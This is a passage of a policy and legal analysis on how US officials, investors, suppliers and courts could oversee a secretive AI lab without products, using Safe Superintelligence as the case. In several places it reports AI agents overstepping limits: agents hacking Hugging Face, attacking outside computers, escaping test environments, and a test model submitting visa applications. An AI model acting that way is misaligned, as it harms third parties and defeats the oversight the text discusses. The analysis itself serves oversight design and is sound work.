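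The SI Force is a committee of officials, and Congress has given it no powers of its own. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

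Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which labs warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system could be useful for unreleased models, since hackers can steal them and they can break out of tests, but no law would require SSI to use it.

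The auditor deadline came out of a meeting on 3 December with the companies that had signed the accord. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to hold a board review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

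The deadline rests on the companies' agreement, so a company could miss it without breaking any law. A company could also meet it by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

SSI did not sign the accord, so the deadline doesn't apply to it. Nvidia signed and has invested in SSI, but Nvidia's promise covers only its own models. SSI could join voluntarily, and an external audit doesn't require a released model. But SSI would have less to gain than the six signatories, which depend on customers and on the government's goodwill whenever they launch a product.

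### Subpoenas from Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony from almost anyone, as long as Congress could legislate on the subject. AI safety clearly qualifies. A committee may agree to keep a lab's trade secrets confidential. Defying a subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

Committees choose their targets largely from the news. In early December 2026 members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about a company that may have diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely, and expected many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January. The committees had a named company, a suspected shipment and months of press reports to work from.

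A congressional committee could ask SSI to list its models, how much computation each one took and what its staff use them for. It could put the same questions to Nvidia, whose staff have seen some of the research. Witnesses who lied would risk prosecution. But few committees have the staff to test a model, and a committee can't order a company to turn one off. To do that, Congress would have to pass a law, either with the President's signature or over his veto.

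### Information orders from the FTC

Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding law lets the agency order companies to answer written questions about their business and management, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In a 1950 case about salt producers, the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand reports out of no more than "official curiosity", provided that the questions are relevant, reasonably clear and within its authority.

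The Commission has already used this power on AI. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about companion chatbots. The power covers companies whose business affects commerce. SSI hires staff, rents offices and takes investors' money, so it would struggle to argue that its lack of sales exempts it.

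The FTC must not publish trade secrets, but it can describe an industry in general terms. It usually sends each set of questions to nine companies or fewer, because sending identical questions to ten or more requires approval from the White House budget office. GeekWire counted twelve labs without products, so the FTC would need that approval to send them all the same questions.

Officials could use a section 6(b) order to learn about a lab, and perhaps to verify some of what they learned if they asked for supporting documents, but the order would give them very little authority to change anything. The FTC can act against deception, unfair practices and unfair competition, but to prove a practice unfair it normally has to show a substantial injury to consumers. A lab with no consumers could mislead its investors, but the FTC would have difficulty showing that an experiment inside the lab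 had harmed the public.

Ferguson's seat on the SI Force makes such an inquiry easier to imagine, and the Commission could begin one without a new law. But the Trump administration may not want it to do so. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

### Lawsuits and prosecutions

People harmed by a lab can sue it even if it has no products. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a nonprofit legal group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. Duball reports that they argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. Agents from a lab that had never released a model could do the same damage, and the victims could sue on the same grounds.

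If such a lawsuit survives its early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal records and question employees under oath. They can also ask the judge for an order to prevent more harm. But they have to know who harmed them. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If a lab kept quiet, its victims might not know whom to sue.

Criminal investigators have stronger tools, including search warrants, which the FBI used at Rocky Flats. But they need evidence of a crime, and building a very powerful model and using it privately isn't one. The main federal law on hacking generally requires that someone intentionally gained access without permission. Prosecutors might struggle to prove this if a model broke into a computer and none of its developers had meant it to. Fraud is simpler, since lying to investors about a model can be a crime even if the company's shares don't trade publicly.

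### How much officials need to know first

The Invention Secrecy Act could add one more means of control, but only if the lab applied for a patent. The other powers also need some event or piece of information before officials can use them well:

| Power | What officials could learn or check at SSI | What they could stop | What they would need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control order | Licence applications and export records | Access by foreign nationals | A model they could describe and a reason to fear it |
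| Defense Production Act reports | Training plans, security, test results and computing power | Nothing directly | A new presidential order and an Act still in force |
| SI Force deadlines | Nothing unless SSI joins | Nothing | SSI's consent |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and sworn testimony | Nothing without a new law | A committee willing to ask |
| FTC information order | Written answers and documents | Deceptive or unfair practices | A decision to study such labs |
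| Lawsuit or prosecution | Internal records | Conduct that a judge finds unlawful | A victim or evidence of a crime |

Except for President Biden's 2023 reporting order, these powers work case by case. Officials choose a company and make a one-time inquiry about something they have already heard of, whereas the Navy received cost reports on the A-12 every month, even when it had no concerns. The 2023 order covered a whole class of companies, so even a developer unknown to officials had to report once it planned a large enough training run.

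The need to know what to ask is less of an obstacle with SSI than it sounds, because the company's name, founders and main investors are public. An FTC lawyer could write the obvious questions in a morning, and SSI would probably have to answer them. The answers would start to go out of date as soon as the lab began its next training run, and the FTC would have to decide to ask again. The FTC might never question a small lab that had raised its money quietly.

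## Can investors and chip suppliers do what the government customer did?

Nvidia got to see research at Safe Superintelligence (SSI) without a subpoena, because it had money and chips that SSI wanted. The Navy got access to its contractors' work in much the same way. Private backers could therefore take over some of the government sponsor's oversight, if they wanted to.

### What Nvidia learned

Because Nvidia saw SSI's research before investing, SSI needed an outsider's favourable opinion to get the money. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing systems, so Nvidia's engineers should keep learning something about SSI's work.

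Their announcement doesn't mention a board seat, regular reports to Nvidia or any safety conditions. Companies often leave such terms out of press releases, so Nvidia may have some of them. The announcement also leaves open whether Nvidia's staff tested a model or only watched a presentation.

SSI said publicly that its research had become "worth scaling" and that the extra computing power would arrive within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia's staff were presumably also checking whether the research was worth scaling. An investor mainly wants to know whether an idea will work and make money. It has reason to ask about safety when an accident would be expensive for the company, and less reason when the harm would fall on other people.

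So Nvidia has knowledge and perhaps some means of verification. Its authority depends on unpublished terms, and it answers to its own shareholders. As a public company, it has to file financial reports, like the one in which General Dynamics revealed its loss on the A-12. But Nvidia is so large that a loss on SSI could go unnoticed in the total for all its private investments.

### What investors can get by contract

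Investors in a private company have the rights they negotiate. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade group, publishes a model agreement that many start-ups adapt. It gives major investors the right to receive regular financial statements and the company's budget, visit the company, examine its books and question its executives. The company can refuse to show them anything it reasonably considers a trade secret, and can deny these rights to competitors.

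For an AI lab, the trade-secret exception could cover nearly everything a safety inspector would want to see. SSI has a particular reason to be careful about what it discloses because its backers, according to SiliconANGLE, include Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind builds rival models.

A board seat gives an investor more power, because directors can ordinarily see the company's internal records and a majority of them can dismiss the chief executive. But founders often keep enough votes to choose most of the board, and directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Investors' own vetoes usually cover decisions like selling the company or issuing new shares, not which experiments the company runs.

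Investors can also pay in stages, as the Navy did with progress payments, releasing each instalment when the company reaches a milestone. A safety condition would make a good milestone. For example, an investor could hold back $1 billion until outside testers had tried and failed to break a model out of the lab's test environment.

Few investors have much reason to insist on inspections. Globes reported, on thin evidence, that SSI was under pressure to deliver a product, and investors who want one would probably use their leverage to speed the lab up. An investor who demanded inspections might also lose the deal to one who didn't. FutureSearch points out that SSI took Nvidia's money without disclosing a new valuation, which suggests SSI can be choosy about terms.

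Sutskever has seen firsthand what investors prioritize. In November 2023, he and other OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman. Investors and most of the staff pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within days.

Shareholders have one legal right that bears directly on safety. They can sue directors for failing to oversee it. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell, a privately held company, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board allegedly had no system for hearing about food safety problems. If SSI is a Delaware corporation, as most venture-backed companies are, its directors have a similar duty. But the Blue Bell shareholder sued after people had died. The court also relied partly on food safety laws, and an AI lab has far fewer such laws to obey.

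### Lying to investors

US securities law requires little disclosure from a company that sells its shares privately. The company usually files a short form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that lists its executives, its directors and the amount raised, but it doesn't have to describe its research. A company with more than $10 million in assets generally has to start publishing regular reports once 2,000 people hold its shares, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. A lab of 50 people with a few dozen backers can stay well below both limits.

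The ban on fraud, however, also applies to private sales. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits anyone from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling shares, or from leaving out a material fact when the omission makes their other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A person violates the rule only if they acted knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly.

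Suppose a lab raising $500 million tells investors that its best model has never escaped from a test, although its managers know that it escaped twice in March. Investors would want to know about the escapes, if only because people harmed by the lab could sue it, so the claim is probably fraudulent. The SEC could sue the lab even if no investor had lost money, and the Justice Department could prosecute. Investors who lost money because of the lie could sue for damages.

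Now suppose the managers disclose both escapes and the investors buy the shares anyway. The lab keeps running the same experiments behind the same weak barriers. The danger to everyone else hasn't changed, but securities law gives officials no reason to intervene because the managers have told the truth.

The managers might also say nothing about escapes. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that pure silence isn't fraud under this part of Rule 10b-5, although a half-truth can be. Courts tend to dismiss vague assurances such as "safety comes first" as too general to mislead anyone. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a lab to tell investors very little about safety, or only something vague.

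The blood-testing company Theranos shows how the law treats investors differently from everybody else. It raised more than $700 million privately by making false claims about its technology, and it gave patients unreliable results. In January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges that concerned patients.

The SEC's power to investigate may be the most useful part of securities law for overseeing a secretive lab. Once the SEC suspects fraud, it can subpoena test results and emails to find out whether a safety claim was true. It also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. SB 53's special protection covers only safety staff, whereas any employee can apply for an SEC award, though they need a false statement to report.

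### What a supplier can see and withhold

A chip company knows how many chips a customer has ordered and usually where it has sent them, but it knows much less about them after delivery. Nvidia has developed software that reports the location and condition of its chips, but customers choose whether to install it. In August 2025, the company said that its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one. Nvidia could put pressure on a customer by withholding repairs, software support and undelivered chips. If it spreads SSI's deliveries over the promised 12 months, it will have some of this leverage until about July 2027.

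A cloud company, which rents out computers in its own data centres, knows more. It can see how many chips a lab is using, for how long, and how much electricity they use. From this it could estimate whether the lab had used enough computation to pass the threshold in California's and New York's laws. But it couldn't tell from its billing records whether the lab had trained one huge model or run hundreds of small experiments, and contracts and encryption generally keep it from looking at the models themselves.

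It could also switch off the computers, which is a more immediate power than the Navy had over the A-12's builders. The Navy could stop paying them but couldn't turn off their factories.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had reviewed its own business records without looking at the unit's data. By the time it acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Journalists had told Microsoft what to look for, and nobody is likely to do that for a lab that keeps its work secret.

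Suppliers also have strong reasons to leave a good customer alone. Globes expects Nvidia to get its investment in SSI back through chip sales, so Nvidia would lose sales and damage its own investment if it stopped supplying the lab. SSI could also go back to Google, whose chips it mainly used before, and Nvidia seems keen to prevent that. Nvidia's similar deal with Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, combines an investment with at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems. *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes both deals as a way to tie famous founders to Nvidia's chips and put pressure on its competitors.

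The Pentagon also needed the A-12's contractors, and was lenient with them when it sought repayment. But it had bought the aircraft to use, so it cared whether the aircraft flew, whereas a chip supplier gets paid whether or not its customer's research is safe.

### Government testing by agreement

A lab can invite government testers in. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements to do this in August 2024, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, which meant those five companies but not SSI.

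The testers get unusually good access. By May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it easier to see what a model could do if misused. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

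An agreement like this would give SSI an outsider who can check its models for danger, which even a facility clearance wouldn't do. Timing the tests would be difficult, though. Most companies bring in CAISI before a launch, and the separate White House framework asks developers for access up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). SSI would need an agreement that doesn't depend on a launch, with tests at the end of each large training run, for example. This should be possible, because NIST describes its agreements as flexible and they cover research as well as testing before release.

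The testers can't order SSI to fix anything, though. NIST says the agreements support voluntary improvements. Its announcement gives no end date and no penalty for leaving. Because the arrangement is voluntary, SSI could presumably stop sharing its models at any time, and it would be most tempted to do so just after a bad result.

CAISI has also become less accountable to the public. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It was still not publishing them in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI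 safety are reporting* (2026). Some hope this will bring it more money and influence, while critics worry the White House will soften its findings to please the industry.

Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and it has no permanent director. It hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

Outsiders can't easily check the rules of government testing either. The Commerce Department took down its web page about the May agreements without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The administration also refused to give key documents on the White House framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Under that framework, the director of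 the National Security Agency helps set the standard for dangerous models and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider could catch a mistake.

If SSI signed up under these conditions, some officials would know more about its models, but voters would have little way to judge what the officials did with that knowledge.

### Hired auditors

SSI could also hire auditors, as the companies in the White House accord have promised to do by the end of December. A good auditor could read internal test results, interview staff and repeat some experiments. It could also return every few months, which would be much closer to the Navy's monthly reports than a single test before a launch would be.

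But the lab would choose the auditor, pay it and decide what it may see. Financial auditors have the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that were badly misleading, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

As a partial answer, the Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors for the White House framework. These centres work mainly for the government, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Their reliance on federal agencies might make them slow to criticise the government, but that matters less when they are examining a private lab.

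A lab can usually end an audit by letting the contract run out or paying the auditor to leave early. Investors could make this harder by writing the audit into their own agreement with the lab and requiring the lab to send them the full report. The lab would then need their consent to end the audit, though they might well give it if the audit was delaying a product they wanted.

### Taking a government contract

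SSI could gain a government sponsor by doing some work for the government. The amount of oversight would depend on the contract. Classified work would bring security inspectors, and a contract priced on SSI's costs would bring auditors, but neither group would necessarily learn anything about SSI's other research.

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies show how light the terms can be. The Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each, using a type of agreement that Congress has exempted from many of the usual purchasing rules. OpenAI signed through a separate subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector. SSI could do the same to keep government staff at some distance from its main lab.

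The size of the contract also matters. KMS Fusion came to depend on federal money because its founder was running out of his own. A $10 million contract would be about 0.14% of the $7 billion or more that SSI has raised, so a threat to cancel it would put little pressure on the company.

A government customer also uses its power to get what it wants, and it may not want caution. For example, the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models. An agency that paid SSI for a powerful model might press it to go faster, as some of SSI's investors reportedly have.

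SSI would have to finish the agreed work or pay for breaking the contract. After that, it could decline to bid again and give up any clearance.

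## When may officials inspect a private laboratory that has not agreed to it?

A company that signs a government contract often gives up part of its right to keep officials out. The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zap v. United States* (1946). The Navy had hired Zap, an aeronautical engineer, to experiment with aircraft wings and arrange test flights, for his costs plus a fixed fee. He paid a test pilot about $2,500, but the cheque in his books was for $4,000, and he billed the Navy for that amount.

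In 1942 FBI agents spent several weeks going through Zap's books, under the authority of a Navy accountant and a cost inspector. Zap was away when they started and protested when he returned, but they continued, and his bookkeeper gave them a cheque.

The agents had no valid warrant, but Zap's contract required him to keep his accounts open to the government at all times. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had accepted this "in order to obtain the government's business", and so had waived any privacy in documents related to his government contracts. Three justices dissented because they thought the agents shouldn't have kept the cheque, but they agreed that the contract and the wartime laws on contractors allowed the inspection.

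In March 1947, less than nine months after the judgment, the justices vacated it and ordered the trial court to dismiss the charges. Their short order, also called *Zap v. United States* (1947), contained no explanation beyond a citation to *Ballard v. United States* (1946), which condemned the deliberate exclusion of women from federal juries in states where women could serve. The Court therefore overturned Zap's conviction for a reason unrelated to the search. The vacated *Zap* opinion has less authority than an ordinary Supreme Court decision, though judges have continued to cite it as an example of a search by consent.

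Zap's consent covered only the records of his Navy contracts, and a lab without a contract has waived nothing.

### Warrants and the right to object first

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and it covers businesses as well as homes. In *See v. Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court also ruled for the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had turned away a federal workplace safety inspector.

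Both cases concerned administrative inspections, in which an official enters a business or examines its records to check that it is following the rules, without suspecting a crime. Officials can get a warrant for this more easily than the FBI could for Rocky Flats, because they don't need evidence of a violation. They can instead show a judge that a statute provides for the inspection and that they chose the company under a neutral plan, such as a schedule that covers the whole industry. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

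Judges sometimes refuse to issue inspection warrants. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, a federal court in Texas refused one for an immigration raid on a workplace in May 2025 because officials needed to meet the higher standard for a criminal search.

Officials may not need a warrant to inspect records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this down by five votes to four because it gave owners no precompliance review, meaning a chance to object before facing a penalty.

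The majority thought that giving owners a chance to object before a search would burden the police very little. An officer can fill in a subpoena, usually a simple form, without suspecting wrongdoing. Most owners will comply, and the few who object can ask a neutral official, such as an administrative judge, to cancel it. An officer who thinks someone will alter the register in the meantime can guard it until the hearing. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought a quick look at a guest register was reasonable without a subpoena or a hearing.

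Officials can also enter without a warrant in a real emergency. A model attacking hospitals from a lab's computers would presumably count.

### Junkyards, mines and massage parlours

Courts make an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners should expect inspectors. In the leading case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers without a warrant entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles there. He had neither. The officers checked serial numbers against a police computer and found that some of the cars and parts were stolen. Nobody could establish at trial why they had picked his yard that day.

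The Supreme Court upheld the search. It ruled that officials may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant on three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulations won't work properly unless officials can inspect without warrants.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must make clear to owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

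In *Patel*, the majority counted only four industries that the Court had classed as closely regulated in the previous 45 years: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify because they weren't "intrinsically dangerous" and because rules about business licences and clean sheets were too ordinary to count as close regulation. According to Rory Little's *Opinion analysis* on SCOTUSblog, this means that most government inspection programs now need precompliance review.

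Lower courts have given inspectors more latitude than that suggests. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless searches of a massage business and rejected the owner's argument that *Patel* had changed the law. Business groups are still trying to narrow the exception for closely regulated industries. In *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, for example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told another appeals court that a trial judge had defined that category too broadly.

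### Applying the conditions to an AI lab

Suppose Congress required every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to register and keep certain records. Inspectors could visit each developer up to four times a year, during working hours, without notice or a warrant. They could read its training logs and safety tests, interview staff and test the model themselves, and it would be a crime to refuse them.

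Before applying the three conditions, a court would have to decide whether AI development is closely regulated, and the statute would be weakest on this point. Junk dealers in Brooklyn had been subject to inspections for at least 140 years when Burger's case arose. Software companies, the businesses most similar to AI labs, have no such history. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and most of its duties don't apply to a lab without revenue.

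The government's best answer is a footnote in *Burger*. The justices repeated an earlier warning that it would be absurd to consider only how long an industry has been regulated, because officials could then never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. But nuclear plants had detailed federal licences and safety rules for inspectors to enforce. Congress would have to write something comparable for AI, and a lab could object that the same statute was creating the close regulation and relying on it to justify inspections without a warrant. The lawyers for Los Angeles didn't argue that the city's hotel inspection law itself made hotels a closely regulated industry, and the majority called this wise.

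The two sides would also argue about whether the lab's models are dangerous in themselves. A lab could compare them to hotel rooms, which are harmless even though criminals sometimes use them. Officials could point to the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that attacked outside computers during tests, before any customer had misused them.

If the government got past this stage, it would easily meet the first condition, because preventing mass casualties is at least as substantial an interest as preventing car theft.

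It would be harder to prove that inspections without a warrant are necessary. In *Burger*, stolen cars passed through junkyards so quickly that police needed surprise to find them. A training run that takes months can't disappear in the time a judge takes to review a warrant application. A lab could delete test results or disconnect a model from its tools much faster, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about falsified hotel registers, because officials could make it about any records and can get a warrant without alerting the business first.

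The statute would probably meet the third condition. Los Angeles had let officers visit any hotel as often as they liked, whereas this statute limits when inspectors may come and what they may examine. Its drafters would have to avoid adding much to the inspectors' powers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists methods for checking that developers are obeying limits on research. Some are routine, such as keeping records and producing them on request, but others, such as software that monitors employees, would be much harder to describe as an inspection with a limited scope.

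A legal challenge to Maine's tracking of lobster boats could affect the more intrusive methods. The state requires the boats to carry GPS trackers that run around the clock. In April 2026, the Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* urged the Supreme Court to hear the challenge, and the Liberty Justice Center's *Thompson v. Wilson* argued that even closely regulated businesses may be entitled to precompliance review. A device that constantly reported how a lab was using its chips would raise much the same questions.

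State legislators would face a further obstacle in New York, whose highest court declined in 1992 to follow *Burger* under the state's own constitution.

### Licences and warrants as substitutes for consent

Congress could try to secure consent like Zap's by requiring a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about a gun dealer in 1972, because anyone who takes a federal gun licence knows that inspections come with it. Inspectors can visit Select Agent laboratories on comparable terms. But Zap could have turned down the Navy and gone on designing wings, while a lab that refused this licence would have to give up its main research. A court might therefore decide that the licence gave the lab fair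 warning of inspections but that the lab did not freely consent to them.

The safer course is to let inspectors ask for entry and, if the lab refuses, ask a judge for a warrant. This would avoid most of the argument about closely regulated industries. A neutral inspection plan would also be easy to write for such a small industry, since officials could visit every registered lab each quarter. When a lab objected, getting a warrant would take some paperwork and perhaps a few days.

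Congress would still have to pass safety or record-keeping rules, because an administrative warrant lets officials check whether a company is obeying the law, and they would have nothing to check if a lab had no relevant duties. The statute should also state clearly that inspectors may run tests on a model, because a subpoena for documents would get them the results of past tests but might not require the lab to run new ones.

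### Who owns what the inspectors see

Inspectors at an AI lab would see its most valuable secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. To register its pesticides, Monsanto had given the EPA health, safety and environmental data that cost the company more than $23.6 million to develop. It sued because the EPA could use the data to assess competitors' applications and publish some of it.

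The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that the EPA would keep trade secrets confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before then, when there was no such guarantee, or afterward, when companies had notice of how the EPA might use or disclose their data. In the U.S. Supreme Court's view, Monsanto had voluntarily submitted the later data in exchange for the benefits of registration.

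An ordinary inspection shouldn't amount to a taking, because a lab's training method stays secret if the inspector tells nobody about it. It could become a taking if officials publish the method or give it to a competitor, including a government laboratory like the one that competed with KMS.

A lab with no products would have a stronger argument than Monsanto had that it was not making a voluntary exchange, because it wouldn't be getting permission to sell anything. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce wasn't a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. A lab could say the same about doing research in its own building. Even if it won, the usual remedy would be compensation, not an end to the inspections. But the compensation could be very large, because the value of a lab like SSI lies largely in its ideas.

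Congress can reduce this risk by deciding before the first inspection who may see the information and what officials may publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes SB 53's exemption allowing companies to remove trade secrets from what they publish as a safety valve. The exemption makes claims for compensation less likely, but the public learns less.

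### Forcing a lab to describe itself

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case, courts are fairly lenient about laws that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. Elon Musk's company xAI is now trying to narrow that rule.

California's AB 2013 requires developers who offer AI systems to Californians to publish summaries of the data used to train them. xAI argued that this took its trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political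 speech, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Sokhansanj thinks xAI's claims will be hard to win, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. xAI wants to limit *Zauderer* to preventing deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would call into question many other AI transparency rules, including those in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

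The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, defends transparency laws on the grounds that they help users make informed decisions. That argument applies to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but not to a lab with no users. Such a lab also isn't advertising or selling anything to the public, so a court might not treat its reports as commercial speech. SSI could therefore have a stronger free-speech objection to a compulsory public report than xAI does.

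Keeping the reports confidential may not solve the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, although the state was supposed to keep the assessments private. The judges objected to making companies give opinions on a controversial subject. In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The blocked reports take much more estimation and judgement than the others, which companies can base largely on measurements.

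Officials would have a stronger legal basis for asking a lab how much computation it had used, or whether a model had ever escaped from a test, than for asking its opinion of the catastrophic risks. Inspectors could assess those risks themselves from the lab's existing records.

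## What would new legislation have to provide, and do the bills of 2026 provide it?

Inspectors need a lab to visit and rules to check. The sponsor of a secret program got both from its contract. For self-funded labs, Congress would have to put equivalent terms into a statute. Six elements would replace most of what the sponsor supplied:

1. a trigger that doesn't depend on sales or release, so that a lab's duties begin while it is still training its models;
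2. registration, so that officials know which labs exist without reading about them in the news;
3. regular reports on unreleased models, like the monthly cost reports on the A-12;
4. a right to inspect, used by staff who understand the work and can keep it secret;
5. a power to order a halt;
6. a protected route for employees who want to report a danger.

The powers to receive reports, inspect a lab and stop its work depend on one another. Officials need reports to know when to stop a lab, and they need inspections to check that the reports are true.

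The reports would have to cover how a lab uses a model as well as what the model can do. Kwon and Casper point out that AI companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which are designed to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's code and start training runs. A model with those permissions is riskier than the same model in a chat window, so the lab should list the permissions and report again when they change. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have a similar duty to update their reports after material changes, such as giving a model additional tools, but they decide for themselves which changes are material.

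Nuclear power is a better precedent for inspections than the security visits that come with a facility clearance. As Kwon and Casper note, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has on-site inspectors at nuclear facilities who can see monitoring data in real time. Inspectors at an AI lab would need to pass background checks and be barred from moving straight to a competitor. They should also test models on the lab's own computers, so that no copy of the weights leaves the building.

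A halt order is useful only if the lab can carry it out. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Congress would still have to decide who could order a lab to use the switch.

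Officials would also have to answer to somebody for how they used these powers. Another of Moran's bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This resembles the reporting rules for special access programs and shares their drawback, that very few members of Congress would be told.

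### Choosing a trigger

The trigger decides which labs the other five elements reach, and every possible trigger would miss some kind of lab.

#### Training compute

Most legislators have chosen a compute threshold, which allows duties to begin as soon as training starts. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does.

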